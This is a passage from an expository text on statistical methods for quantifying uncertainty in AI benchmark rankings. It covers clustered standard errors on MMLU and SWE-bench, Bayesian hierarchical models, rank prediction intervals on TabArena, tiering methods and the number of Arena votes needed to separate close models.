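A prior based on other evidence can reduce the noise when there are few attempts. Hariri and colleagues tried basing the prior on each model's *greedy* answers, which the model produces by always choosing the most probable next token. The greedy answer to each problem counts as one extra attempt, so it has as much weight as the data after one attempt but very little after 80.

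The table shows the effect with one ordinary attempt per problem. Its agreement values are Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that equals 1 when two orders are the same and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

| Competition | Agreement between greedy and ordinary order | Change in agreement with the reference | Reduction in spread across samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrUMO 2025 | 0.77 | +0.049 | 52% |
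| AIME 2024 | 0.74 | +0.020 | 42% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.66 | +0.008 | 17% |
| HMMT 2025 | 0.64 | −0.022 | 16% |

The prior made the rankings more stable on all four competitions but brought them closer to the reference on only three. It helped most where greedy and ordinary answers ranked the models similarly. When the researchers combined the competitions, the prior reduced agreement with the reference from 0.865 to 0.786, or roughly seven more reversed pairs.

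On AIME 2024, Phi-4-reasoning-plus ranked fourth with an accuracy of 75.3% over 80 ordinary attempts, but its greedy answers were right only 53.3% of the time, which would put it 12th. Because the prior is based on greedy answers, it pulls such a model down in every sample, which makes the ranking more consistent but less accurate.

Results from an earlier version of a model carry the same risk. *Don't Pass@k* simulates eight models and then changes each one slightly, which alters their order in about 86% of cases. Using the old results as a prior improved the ranking when the new versions had only a few attempts. But a prior based on 16 old attempts per question made the ranking worse once the new versions had more data of their own. Before greedy answers are used as a prior, Hariri and colleagues recommend checking on a small pilot sample that these answers rank the models like ordinary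 answers do. Without that check, they recommend the uniform prior.

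## Questions, subjects, prompts and training runs as sources of uncertainty

An interval covers only the kinds of variation included in its calculation. The intervals for repeated attempts in the previous section treat the questions as fixed. With thousands of attempts per question, they would become very narrow, yet a new set of questions could still put the models in a different order. Before calculating an interval for a rank, an analyst therefore has to decide what would change if the test were repeated, such as the questions, the subjects, the wording of the prompts or the training of the models.

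### Three analyses of the same answers

Neuhof and Benjamini show how much this decision matters with data from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects. They drew 100 questions at random from each subject and used the answers of 15 language models to each question under 100 wordings of the prompt, which gives 570,000 answers per model.

They test each pair of models and build rank sets with Holm's procedure. The tests compare the two models' scores on each *unit*, which can be a single answer, a subject or a prompt wording. The test statistic is

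t = d̄ / (s / √n)

where d̄ is the average difference between the two models, s is the standard deviation of the difference from unit to unit, and n is the number of units. The analyst compares t with a t-distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, which demands slightly larger values than the normal distribution when there are few units.

The numerator is the same whichever unit the analyst chooses, because every subject has the same number of questions and every question appears with the same prompts. Only the denominator and the degrees of freedom change.

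With single answers as units, each model's rank set contains only one place, so the order looks certain. With subjects as units, the rank sets overlap, and three models could be fourth. With prompts as units, the results look much like those for single answers. The larger number of prompts doesn't explain the difference from subjects, since the results were similar with only 57 randomly chosen prompts.

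An invented example shows where the differences come from. The last column gives the lead one model needs over another at the first step of Holm's procedure, with 14 rivals.

| Unit | Number | Standard deviation of the difference | Standard error | Lead needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 570,000 | 50 points | 0.07 | 0.2 points |
| Question, averaged over prompts | 5,700 | 40 points | 0.53 | 1.5 points |
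| Subject | 57 | 5 points | 0.66 | 2.0 points |
| Prompt wording | 100 | 0.8 points | 0.08 | 0.2 points |

Treating single answers as independent makes the standard error much too small, because a model tends to answer a question the same way however the prompt is worded. A hundred answers to one question contain little more information than one answer. In this example, most of the increase from 0.07 to 0.66 comes from no longer counting each question a hundred times, and only the last step, from 0.53 to 0.66, reflects real differences between subjects.

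Neuhof and Benjamini's results support the conclusion that subjects matter more than prompts, but the rank sets for subjects are wide partly because of chance in which 100 questions represent each subject. None of their three analyses of the whole benchmark uses questions as units. Within single subjects, where they did use questions as units, questions also varied more than prompts.

Prompts add little uncertainty here because the example averages over 100 of them. The difference between the models has a standard deviation of 0.8 points across prompts. With a single prompt, the standard error from prompt choice would be the full 0.8 points, ten times the standard error in the table.

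Some MMLU subjects hardly separate the models. In virology nearly all 15 models were statistically equivalent, while clinical knowledge split them into several groups. In 27 of the 57 subjects, at least 14 models could be in the top three. Neuhof and Benjamini also rank the models on only the other 30 subjects, where the models differ, but that ranking doesn't describe performance on MMLU as a whole.

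### Clustered standard errors

Many tests contain groups of related questions, such as several questions about one passage of text. A model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. Miller recommends *clustered standard errors* for such tests, a method from the social sciences. The formula adds a term for every pair of questions in the same group, or cluster:

clustered SE = √( SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄) )

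SE is the ordinary standard error, s_i is the score on question i, s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different questions within a cluster. If the results within clusters are unrelated, the products tend to cancel, leaving the ordinary standard error. If all the questions in a cluster always have the same result, each cluster counts as a single observation.

Miller calculated both standard errors for Anthropic models on three tests. DROP and RACE-H test reading comprehension, and MGSM has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages.

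| Test | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary SE | Clustered SE | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |

Survey statisticians summarise the effect in one formula. With m questions per cluster and a correlation of ρ between results in the same cluster, the variance grows by a factor of

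1 + (m − 1) × ρ

For MGSM, the variance grows by a factor of 1.88², or about 3.5. With ten questions per cluster, this implies a within-cluster correlation of 0.28. The 2,500 questions therefore contain about as much information as 700 independent ones.

For a ranking, the analyst should cluster the *differences* between two models, because a passage equally hard for both does not affect their order. To calculate the standard error of the mean difference with Miller's formula, the analyst adds up the deviations d − d̄ within each cluster, squares each total, sums the squares, takes the square root and divides by n. When all clusters have the same size, this standard error is almost the same as that of a t-test with clusters as units. For 57 subjects, the two differ by a factor of √(56/57), or less than 1%. Neuhof and Benjamini's analysis by subject is therefore effectively a clustered analysis.

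### When there are few clusters

Clustered standard errors also rely on large samples, and the number of clusters matters more than the number of questions. Bowyer and colleagues simulated small tests in which groups of questions differed in difficulty, and found that both ordinary and clustered intervals contained the true score less often than they should have.

Their alternative is a Bayesian model. It draws an AI model's success rate on each group from a beta distribution whose mean is the AI model's overall true score, and a spread parameter controls how much the groups differ. A program draws many pairs of true score and spread from the prior, weights each pair by the probability that it would produce the observed results, and resamples the pairs in proportion to their weights. The middle 95% of the resampled true scores is the credible interval.

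This method was the only one Bowyer and colleagues compared that had the right coverage at every sample size. The comparison favoured it, because they generated the data from the same model and prior that they used in the analysis. When they generated data from other distributions, the Bayesian intervals still generally did at least as well as those based on a normal approximation. They accept that normal approximations work when a test has enough independent questions, but point out that it is hard to say in advance how many are enough.

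*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) shows the same problem with real results. It uses GSM-Symbolic, a mathematics test that generates many variants of each problem from a template. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems and scored one small language model on them. The standard deviation of the score across draws was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 different templates, and 9.2 points when they were ten variants of each of ten templates. Ordinary 95% intervals were about equally wide in both cases, so the share that contained the model's score on the full pool fell from 99% to 51%.

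Resampling whole templates instead of problems raised that share only to 85%. The method fails with even fewer clusters. When Qiu drew 40 tasks from a single code repository in SWE-bench Verified, resampling repositories could only select the same one again, and none of the intervals contained the true value.

A better solution is to estimate the correlation from other data. Results on 15 other questions gave a typical correlation of 0.74 between variants of the same template. With ten variants per template, the standard error should then grow by a factor of √(1 + 9 × 0.74), or about 2.8, which is close to what Qiu measured. Intervals widened this way had 93% to 98% coverage on the tests with repeated templates, but coverage fell as low as 76% for pass@16.

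SWE-bench Verified takes its 500 tasks from only 12 Python repositories. For the typical system, differences between repositories explain 3.4% of the variation in results. If the repositories were equal in size, each would contain about 42 tasks, and the standard error for generalising to other repositories would be larger by a factor of √(1 + 41 × 0.034), or about 1.5. A leader's standard error would rise from 1.8 points to 2.8. The real repositories vary widely in size, which makes the increase larger.

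The effect on ranks is probably smaller. After Qiu adjusted for task difficulty, repositories explained only 1.2% of the variation. Difficulty affects all systems, so comparing two systems on the same tasks cancels much of its effect.

### Predicting a rank on a new task

A company that chooses a model for its own work wants to know how the model will rank on that work. A confidence set for the model's average performance cannot tell it, since the best model on average may be mediocre on many individual tasks. In *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, Neuhof and Benjamini propose a *rank prediction interval* for this purpose. For a table based on N tasks, the procedure for one model is:

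1. Build a 95% rank set for the model on each task, using Holm's procedure.
2. Choose α, the share of new tasks that may fall outside the interval, and calculate k = (N + 1) × α/2, rounded down.
3. Sort the best ranks from the N sets and take the k-th.
4. Sort the worst ranks and take the one in position N + 1 − k.

Suppose a model's rank sets on seven tasks are 3–5, 2–6, 1–2, 4–9, 3–6, 6–10 and 2–4, and α is 50%. Then k is 8 × 0.25 = 2. The sorted best ranks are 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 6, and the second is 2. The sorted worst ranks are 2, 4, 5, 6, 6, 9 and 10, and the sixth is 9. The prediction interval therefore runs from rank 2 to rank 9.

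The proof's main assumption is that the new task is a random draw from the same population as the other seven. If we built a rank set for the new task too, its best rank would be equally likely to take any of the eight positions in the sorted list of best ranks. It can be better than the interval's upper end only if it takes one of the first two positions, which has a probability of at most 2/8, or 25%. The same argument applies to the worst rank, so the new task's whole rank set lies inside the interval at least 50% of the time.

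That rank set itself has up to a 5% chance of being wrong. Adding the three risks gives 25% + 25% + 5% = 55%, so the interval has at least a 45% chance of containing the true rank on the new task.

Neuhof and Benjamini use these settings, 5% and 50%, in both of their applications to real data. Readers used to 95% intervals could misread the charts, because the guaranteed coverage is only 45%. Actual coverage is usually higher, since Holm's rank sets tend to be wider than necessary. In simulations with α at 50%, average coverage ranged from 69% to 99%. On MMLU, they built intervals from 47 subjects and checked them on the other ten, and coverage for every model was at least 45%.

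A stronger guarantee requires much wider intervals. With 51 tasks and α at 5%, k is 1, so the interval runs from the best rank in any of the 51 sets to the worst. This guarantees about 91% coverage, but a single unusual task can extend the interval at either end.

### Results on TabArena

TabArena is a leaderboard for methods that predict one column of a data table from the others. Neuhof and Benjamini analysed its results for 44 models on 51 data sets, treating each data set as a task. With α at 50%, k is 13, so each interval runs from the 13th of the sorted best ranks to the 39th of the sorted worst ranks.

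TabArena orders models by Elo score. One version of the nearest-neighbour method, which predicts from the most similar rows of a table, has a higher Elo score than five other models. But when models are ranked by their prediction intervals, every version of that method is at the bottom. This is probably because the five other models do badly on average but well on some data sets, whereas the nearest-neighbour method rarely does well on any.

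Two of the top models, CatBoost and RealMLP, have identical prediction intervals for different reasons. CatBoost has a wide rank set on most data sets, so its rank is usually uncertain. RealMLP's performance varies much more across data sets than CatBoost's, and its rank sets are narrow on some and wide on others. On a data set about airline customer satisfaction, RealMLP's rank set had a width of 1 and CatBoost's had a width of 6.

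RealMLP's rank sets were also narrower on regression tasks, which predict a number instead of a category. Neuhof and Benjamini infer that RealMLP would probably beat CatBoost on a new regression task. That does not follow from the widths, because a narrower set shows that a rank is more certain, not that it is better.

The guarantee is also doubtful for TabArena because the rank sets rely on repeated cross-validation. Cross-validation here splits a data set into three parts, trains each model on two parts and tests it on the third, then rotates the parts. TabArena repeats this three or ten times with new splits, which gives 9 or 30 results per data set. These results all come from the same rows, but the t-test treats them as independent. The rank sets may therefore be too narrow to meet the proof's requirement that they contain the true rank 95% of the time.

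### Why more data may not narrow the interval

A hierarchical model describes several levels of variation at once, which makes it easier to see what each kind of interval measures. Let D_j be the difference between two models' scores on subject j. A simple version is

D_j = δ + u_j + e_j

where δ is the average difference over all subjects in the population, u_j is the amount by which the true difference on subject j departs from that average, and e_j is the error from testing only some of the questions on the subject.

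In the MMLU example, the standard deviation of 5 points between subjects could come from standard deviations of 3 points for u and 4 for e, since √(3² + 4²) = 5. The table shows the resulting standard errors for three quantities an analyst might want, and how they change with ten times as much data.

| Difference between two models | Now | Ten times the questions per subject | Ten times the subjects |
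|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the same 57 subjects (570 in the last column) | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Average over all subjects in the population | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| True difference on one new subject | 3.1 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Adding more questions per subject does little to make the estimated average over the population of subjects more precise, because it does not reduce the variation between subjects. Adding either questions or subjects does little to improve a prediction about a new subject. A model known to be 2 points better than another on average will still be worse on about a quarter of subjects, so its rank will vary from subject to subject.

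Rank prediction intervals behave the same way. In one of Neuhof and Benjamini's simulations with 30 models, the average interval covered 45% of the distance from first place to last with 20 tasks, and 43% with 60 tasks. More data within each task narrows the rank sets, which narrows the prediction interval until its width reflects only the real differences between tasks.

### Bayesian models with several levels

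Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2025), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, apply a Bayesian hierarchical model to tests that average accuracy over several tasks. For model i and task j,

number right ~ Binomial(N_j, θ_ij)

θ_ij ~ Beta(α_i, β_i)

N_j is the number of questions in task j, and θ_ij is model i's true accuracy on that task. Each model has its own beta distribution, with priors on α_i and β_i. If α_i and β_i were known, the posterior mean of θ_ij would be (α_i + number right) / (α_i + β_i + N_j). Shrinkage therefore pulls accuracy estimates more strongly towards the model's typical accuracy on tasks with few questions. Each posterior draw gives a ranking of the models by their average θ_ij over the tasks, and the share of draws in which a model takes a given rank estimates the probability of that rank.

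Longjohn and colleagues illustrate the benefit with two imaginary models and three tasks of 200, 10,000 and 20,000 questions. Model A answers half the questions in each task correctly. Model B answers 115 of the 200 correctly, and half the questions in each of the other two tasks. B is truly slightly better, but the bootstrap interval for the difference includes zero, while the Bayesian interval runs from 0.3 to 2.1 points in B's favour.

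However, the prior largely determines this result. It gives A an expected accuracy of 50% and B 52.5%, each with the weight of 4,000 answers. Two of the three tasks are exact ties, so most of B's estimated lead comes from the prior assumption that B is better. If both models had A's prior, the estimated lead would be about 0.1 points and the interval would include zero.

Their analysis of real results from the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark uses the same weak priors for every model. The benchmark compares image models on 19 tasks, with 711 to 73,728 test images per task. The top two models averaged 68.0% and 67.6%. After correction for three comparisons, the Bayesian 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.3 to 0.9 points, slightly wider than the bootstrap interval of −0.1 to 0.8. In bootstrap resamples, either model could be first, while the next model's 95% interval for rank contained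 only third place.

These intervals describe the average over the same 19 tasks, so they correspond to the first row of the previous table. To predict accuracy on a new task, an analyst can draw a new θ from each AI model's beta distribution. But separate draws ignore that some tasks are hard for every model, which makes the ranking look less stable than it is. A statistical model avoids this problem if it includes an effect for each task, shared by all the AI models, and a separate effect for each combination of AI model and task.

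*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) proposes a general framework for such models. It comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems. The institute's evaluations often nest repeated attempts within tasks and tasks within broader areas, and they are expensive to run, which keeps samples small. A hierarchical model can use results from similar tasks to improve the estimate for each one. But the fewer tasks there are, the more the estimated variation between them depends on its prior.

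### Repeated training runs

All the analyses so far compare finished models. A researcher who claims that one *training method* is better than another also has to consider that retraining would produce a different model. Longjohn and colleagues leave this variation out because they want to evaluate the models that people will use, and because retraining a large model can take weeks.

In *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared six methods that let a neural network report how uncertain its predictions are, using models small enough to retrain many times. For each of five data sets, they set aside 30% of the rows as a fixed test set. From the rest, they drew 50 random training sets of each size, from 30 rows up to 500 where the data allowed, and trained a new network with every method on each one.

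Their main score, the continuous ranked probability score, measures how far the predicted distribution is from the actual outcome, so lower is better. For method m and training set i, they assume that

score ~ Normal(μ_m + γ_i, σ_m²)

where μ_m is the method's average score and γ_i represents training sets that are easier or harder for all methods. Each method has its own σ_m because some vary more than others between runs.

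The table shows the posterior probability that Monte Carlo dropout has a better average score than deep ensembles. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random parts of a network while it makes predictions, and deep ensembles combine several separately trained networks.

| Training rows | Synthetic | Energy | Concrete | Robot arm (Kin8nm) | Yacht |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.13 |
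| 50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.45 | 1.00 | – |
| 500 | 1.00 | – | 0.95 | 1.00 | – |

The order reverses between 30 and 50 rows on the synthetic data and between 100 and 200 rows on the energy data. Chance variation between runs does not explain these reversals, because the probabilities on either side of each reversal are close to 0 or 1. The better method depends on the data set and the amount of training data, so an interval calculated for one combination does not apply to another.

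Even when the average order of two methods is clear, a single run of each may reverse it. With 50 rows of synthetic data, the probability that dropout was better on average was 1.00, and its lead was about 0.015. The two methods' scores varied from run to run with standard deviations of 0.015 and 0.017. Zhan and colleagues calculate that a new experiment with one run of each method would rank them correctly only 72% of the time. They estimate that, at that training size, the gap would have to be 0.021 for a correct ranking 80% of the time.

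The posterior probabilities are probably too close to 0 and 1. The 50 training sets overlap because they all come from one pool. The yacht data pool has 215 rows, so two training sets of 100 rows share about 47 on average. The test set also stays the same. A probability of 1.00 therefore applies to that pool and test set, and a new sample of the same kind of data could give a less clear result.

Zhan and colleagues also left failed runs out of their published scores, including the 42% of runs of a method called SWAG that did not converge with 30 rows of synthetic data. The networks were tiny by current standards, with two layers of 64 units, and the results do not estimate how much a large language model would vary between training runs.

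### Are a benchmark's tasks a random sample?

Most intervals in this section assume that the questions or tasks are a random sample from a larger population, but benchmark designers almost never choose them that way. MMLU's designers chose its 57 subjects, and the tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 selected repositories.

One response is to treat the benchmark's questions as the whole population. In AI 800-3, the US standards institute NIST distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, performance on a fixed set of questions, from *generalized accuracy*, performance on the larger population of similar questions. If every model has answered every question, benchmark accuracy has no sampling error from the choice of questions, and the only uncertainty left comes from randomness in the models' answers.

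A correction from survey statistics connects the two views. If n questions are drawn from a finite population of N, the part of the standard error due to the choice of questions is multiplied by √(1 − n/N). That part disappears when n equals N and is almost unchanged when N is much larger than n. The same correction applies to subjects. MMLU covers 57 academic subjects, so if only 100 were worth testing, the factor would be √0.43, or about 0.66. Treating the 57 subjects as a sample from an infinite population would then overstate the uncertainty.

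Qiu measured the coverage of ordinary 95% intervals on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Coverage was only 58% when each test took all its problems from 12 of 35 combinations of subject and difficulty, but 99% when the mix stayed fixed. An analyst who plans to keep the same mix in future tests should therefore not count differences between subjects as sampling error.

The argument for assuming the questions are a random sample is that few people care about those particular questions. A company uses a model's score on 500 old software bugs to predict how the model will do on other work, and that prediction is uncertain even if the score is exact. Miller makes the assumption because he wants to measure the underlying skill. The assumption also provides a minimum check on a ranking. If a different selection of tasks from the same source could easily reverse the order of two models,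 that order is unlikely to hold on tasks from elsewhere.

Designers often select benchmark questions because they are difficult for current models, easy to grade or available online. A confidence interval that treats these questions as a random sample then applies to hypothetical questions selected the same way. It does not account for how the selected questions differ from those a user would ask, and collecting more of them does not reduce that difference. Bowyer and colleagues add that questions from different parts of a large benchmark do not come from a single distribution, so pooling them all does not justify using a large-sample formula.

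The assumption of random sampling is easier to defend for questions than for subjects. Within an MMLU subject, one question could often replace another without changing what the test measures, so it is reasonable to treat the questions as a random sample. It is harder to say what population the 57 subjects came from. An analyst who claims only that one model outperforms another on MMLU's subjects can keep the subjects fixed and treat only the questions as random. For a broader claim about academic knowledge, the uncertainty should include variation between subjects, even though their population is vague, because leaving it out assumes that other subjects would give the same average difference between the models.

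Rank prediction intervals depend most on the assumption, since their guarantee holds only if the new task is a random draw from the same population. A company's own data set was not a candidate for TabArena and may differ from all 51 data sets there. The company can check by testing a few leading models on its own data, which also measures the performance it cares about.

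## Tiers, margins and further testing when models cannot be separated

Even after an analyst carefully accounts for error, the data usually cannot separate some models. Calling these models tied may not sort the table into distinct tiers, because one model can be inseparable from two others that differ significantly from each other. Suppose models A, B and C score 84%, 81% and 78% on the same 500 questions, and a gap must exceed 3.5 points to be significant. B is not significantly different from A or C, but A is significantly better than C.

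If tests show that A is better than C but cannot separate B from either, no set of separate tiers fits the results. Putting B in a tier with A implies that B is better than C, and putting B with C implies that A is better than B, but the tests have shown neither. A single tier for all three hides the evidence that A is better than C. This pattern can occur because "not significantly different" only means that a gap is small compared with its error, and two such gaps can add up to a significant one.

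### Critical-difference diagrams

One solution is to let the groups overlap. Demšar's *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (2006) introduced a diagram that does this. The analyst ranks the models on each data set, averages each model's ranks, and marks the averages on a line. Bars then join models whose average ranks differ by less than the critical difference:

CD = q × √( k(k + 1) / 6N )

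Here k is the number of models, N is the number of data sets, and q is a constant that corrects for the number of pairs compared. At the 5% level, q is 1.96 for two models and 2.73 for five. One bar can join A and B and another can join B and C, even when no bar joins A and C.

The weakness is that the result for two models can depend on which other models are ranked with them. Suppose A beats B on 60 of 90 data sets. The table shows the effect of adding three more models.

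| Other models | Average rank of A | Average rank of B | Critical difference | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.33 | 1.67 | 0.21 | A is better |
| Three that are always worse than A and B | 1.33 | 1.67 | 0.64 | No significant difference |
| Three that come between B and A when B wins, and last when A wins | 2.33 | 1.67 | 0.64 | B is better |

The results of A and B are the same in every row. In the last row, A beats B more often than it loses, but it falls to fifth place whenever it loses, which outweighs its wins. Benavoli, Corani and Mangili pointed out in *Should We Really Use Post-Hoc Tests Based on Mean-Ranks?* (2016) that comparing two models by mean rank depends on which other models are included. They recommend tests that use only the two models' own results, such as the sign test or the Wilcoxon signed-rank test.

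### Clusters and diagrams of established orderings

The annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) groups competing systems into non-overlapping clusters. In recent contests, the organisers have drawn a line across the table only where every system above it is significantly better than every system below it. By this rule A, B and C form a single cluster, because B is not significantly different from either A or C. Clustering avoids unsupported claims about order, but it discards the finding that A is better than C.

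*Confidence Diagram of Nonparametric Ranking for Uncertainty Assessment in Large Language Models* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) keeps such findings by drawing only the orderings that the tests establish. An arrow joins two models if one is significantly better, and the diagram leaves out arrows that follow from others. For A, B and C, the diagram would have one arrow, between A and C, and B would be unconnected. Three complete orders fit this diagram: A, B, C; A, C, B; and B, A, C.

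Wang and colleagues find the arrows with a stepwise bootstrap test of all pairs, much like the one Mogstad and colleagues use for rank sets. In large samples, the true order fits the diagram with at least the chosen probability.

One of their simulated examples has 20 models and a 90% confidence level. The diagram places one model at the top, seven below it and twelve at the bottom. The models' possible ranks are therefore 1, 2–8 and 9–20. About 2.4 trillion orders are consistent with the diagram, which is about one in a million of all possible orders.

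This method draws an arrow between two models only if one is better on every prompt in the chosen domain. If each model is better on some prompts, the two stay unordered however much data the analyst collects. Wang and colleagues applied the method to five models on four medical and biological subjects, with GPT-4 as the judge. GPT-4o mini was consistently the best, but the order of the middle models changed with the subject. Alpaca did well in college biology but trailed LLaMA-2 and GPT-3.5 in anatomy and clinical knowledge.

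Established orderings can also define tiers. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) assigns each model a tier based on the longest chain of models above it in which each is established as better than the next. A model with no chain above it is in tier 1, a model whose longest chain contains one model is in tier 2, and so on. A and B would be in tier 1 and C in tier 2.

If the orderings are correct, the true rank of a model in tier 3 is third or worse. The tiers don't show that every model in tier 1 is better than every model in tier 2, since B may be no better than C. Tier 1 also includes any model that the tests cannot place at all, so being in tier 1 does not prove that a model is among the best.

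### Grades that allow some mistakes

Kline, Rose and Walters accept some risk of misordering in exchange for a more informative table. Their paper *A Discrimination Report Card*, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2024, assigns grades using posterior probabilities. If π is the probability that model i is better than model j, giving i the higher grade has an expected cost of

(1 − π) − λπ

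A wrong ordering loses 1 point, a correct one gains λ points, and equal grades score 0. For a single pair, assigning different grades raises the expected score if π, the probability that the ordering is correct, exceeds 1 / (1 + λ). This threshold is 50% when λ = 1, so almost every pair gets different grades, and it rises to 80% when λ = 0.25.

A computer chooses the grades that minimise the total loss over all pairs, which resolves intransitive ties by compromise. Suppose D is better than E with a probability of 76%, E is better than F with 70%, and D is better than F with 89%. With λ = 0.25, only D and F pass the 80% threshold. The grading with the lowest total loss puts D in the higher grade and E and F together in the lower one. It separates D from E even though 76% is just below the threshold, because separating D from F reduces the loss by more than separating D from E adds to it.

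A 2023 working paper used an experiment with fictitious job applications to grade 97 large US employers on how much more often they contacted applicants with distinctively white names than those with distinctively Black names. Four grades explained nearly half of the variation between employers in this gap, with a 5% chance of misordering a randomly chosen pair of employers.

That 5% includes pairs with the same grade, which cannot be in the wrong order, so the average risk for two employers with different grades is higher than 5%. The grades also depend on a prior, unlike rank sets built from tests.

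### Differences too small to matter

With enough data, tests can separate models whose difference has no practical importance. In Neuhof and Benjamini's analysis of MMLU with single answers as units, every model's rank set contained just one place. They repeated the analysis with a margin of 2 percentage points, which requires evidence that one model leads another by more than 2 points. The test subtracts the margin δ from the average difference d̄ before dividing by the standard error:

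t = (d̄ − δ) / (s / √n)

The rank sets then overlapped whether the units were answers, subjects or prompts. For A, B and C, the gap needed for significance would rise from 3.5 to 5.5 points, so A would still be significantly better than C. Adding questions would lower this threshold towards 2 points instead of zero.

An analyst who picks the margin after seeing the results can choose which models appear tied. Neuhof and Benjamini therefore recommend setting it from knowledge of the subject, or estimating it with a separate part of the data or of the error allowance. Even with a margin, ties are not transitive. If the margin is 2 points and three models have true scores of 80%, 78.5% and 77%, the first ties with the second and the second with the third, but the first and third do not tie.

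Failing to show a difference of more than 2 points also does not show that the difference is smaller. A standard equivalence test requires the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference to lie between −2 and +2 points. With 500 questions, accuracies near 80% and a correlation of 0.5, the interval extends 2.9 points on either side of the estimate, so the test could not establish equivalence even if the two scores were identical. If the models were truly equal, the test would need about 3,400 questions to have an 80% chance of establishing equivalence.

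The Bayesian version divides the posterior distribution into three parts. Benavoli, Corani, Demšar and Zaffalon describe it in *Time for a Change* (2017) and call the range of negligible differences the *region of practical equivalence*. For two classifiers, they suggest a region extending 1 point of accuracy either side of zero. The table uses 2 points instead, with a flat prior and an observed lead of 0.4 points for model A over model B.

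| Questions | A better by more than 2 points | Difference within 2 points | B better by more than 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 19% | 72% | 9% |
| 5,000 | 0.2% | 99.8% | below 0.1% |

An ordinary test would find no significant difference in either row, but only the second row strongly supports a tie. The result depends on how large a difference counts as negligible. If the limit were 1 point, the probability of practical equivalence with 5,000 questions would fall from 99.8% to 85%.

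### How many votes it takes

If a small difference does matter, the analyst can collect more data. Suppose two models are 10 points apart on Arena's scale. The better one's chance of winning a vote is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^(−10/400)) = 0.514

With n direct votes between the two, the share of wins has a standard error of about 0.5 / √n. A two-sided 5% test requires a result 1.96 standard errors from 50%. To reach that 80% of the time, the true win rate has to be another 0.84 standard errors away, or 2.80 in total. Therefore

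n = (2.80 × 0.5 / 0.0144)² ≈ 9,500

| True gap | Win rate | Direct votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 50.7% | 37,900 |
| 10 points | 51.4% | 9,500 |
| 20 points | 52.9% | 2,400 |
| 50 points | 57.1% | 380 |
| 100 points | 64.0% | 98 |

Establishing a gap half as large takes about four times as many votes. The observed gap between the top two models on Arena in November 2026 was 7 points. If that was the true gap, establishing it would take about 19,300 direct votes between them. Arena has about 100 votes per pair on average, although votes comparing these two with other models also help.

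Those indirect votes are less efficient for separating a particular pair. If both models play only against well-established opponents of similar strength, each needs 19,000 votes to match the precision of 9,500 direct votes. That is four times as many in total, though the indirect votes also help compare each model with the rest of the table.

The table's figures apply only if the analyst chose the pair in advance. To separate a model from a rival 10 points away while correcting for comparisons with all 426 rivals, the analyst would need about 26,600 direct votes.

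### Checking the results as they arrive

These calculations also assume that the analyst tests the difference once, after a planned number of votes. In practice, people watch the table and stop when the leader looks clear, and every look adds another chance of a false finding. Khosravi and Huo simulated six equally good models on 2,000 questions and checked ordinary rank sets 200 times during each run. At least one check produced a false claim in 30% or 51% of runs, depending on the test, although the nominal rate was 5%. With a single planned check, the rate was below 4%.

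Tests based on betting avoid this problem. An imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit of money and stakes a fraction f of it on model A in every vote. A win for A multiplies the money by 1 + f, and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. If A is no better than B, the gambler cannot expect to make money, and by Ville's inequality the chance that the money *ever* reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The analyst can therefore check after every vote and stop as soon as the money reaches 20 units.

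A second gambler bets on B. The analyst raises both gamblers' targets to 40 units to keep the total risk of declaring a winner between two tied models at 5%. If A is truly 10 points ahead and its backer bets the best possible stake, 2.9% of their money on each vote, the bet on A reaches its target after about 8,900 votes on average. The fixed plan takes 9,500 votes and still has a 20% chance of missing the difference.

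The best stake depends on the unknown gap, so real methods have to estimate it or split the money over several stakes, which takes more votes. Their main advantage is that they can stop early when the gap is larger than expected. If the models are tied, the bets will probably never reach their targets, so the analyst needs a maximum number of votes or a rule for declaring the models practically equivalent.

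Khosravi and Huo extend this method to the ranks of all models on a fixed benchmark. They ask the questions in random order and run a bet for each ordered pair of models. They discard a possible ordering of the whole table when the average of the bets that contradict it becomes large enough. With 95% probability, all the rank sets are correct every time the results are checked. In the simulation with six equal models, the method made a false claim in 1.6% of runs.

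How soon the method separates models depends on the benchmark. Among 20 leading models from an old Open LLM Leaderboard, it had established half of the true orderings halfway through MMLU, but none halfway through ARC-Challenge, a science test. By the end, it had established 99% on MMLU and 82% on ARC-Challenge. Those late gains came partly because the method ranks models by their scores on that fixed set of questions. The models' order on new questions may be much less certain.

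### Choosing what to test next

Spreading new votes evenly wastes many of them on pairs whose order is already clear. In *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons*, Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues (2026) use a sorting algorithm to choose the pairs. Quicksort, for example, compares one model with all the others, divides them into better and worse, and repeats the process within each group. For each pair, the method runs two bets until one reaches its target and decides the winner.

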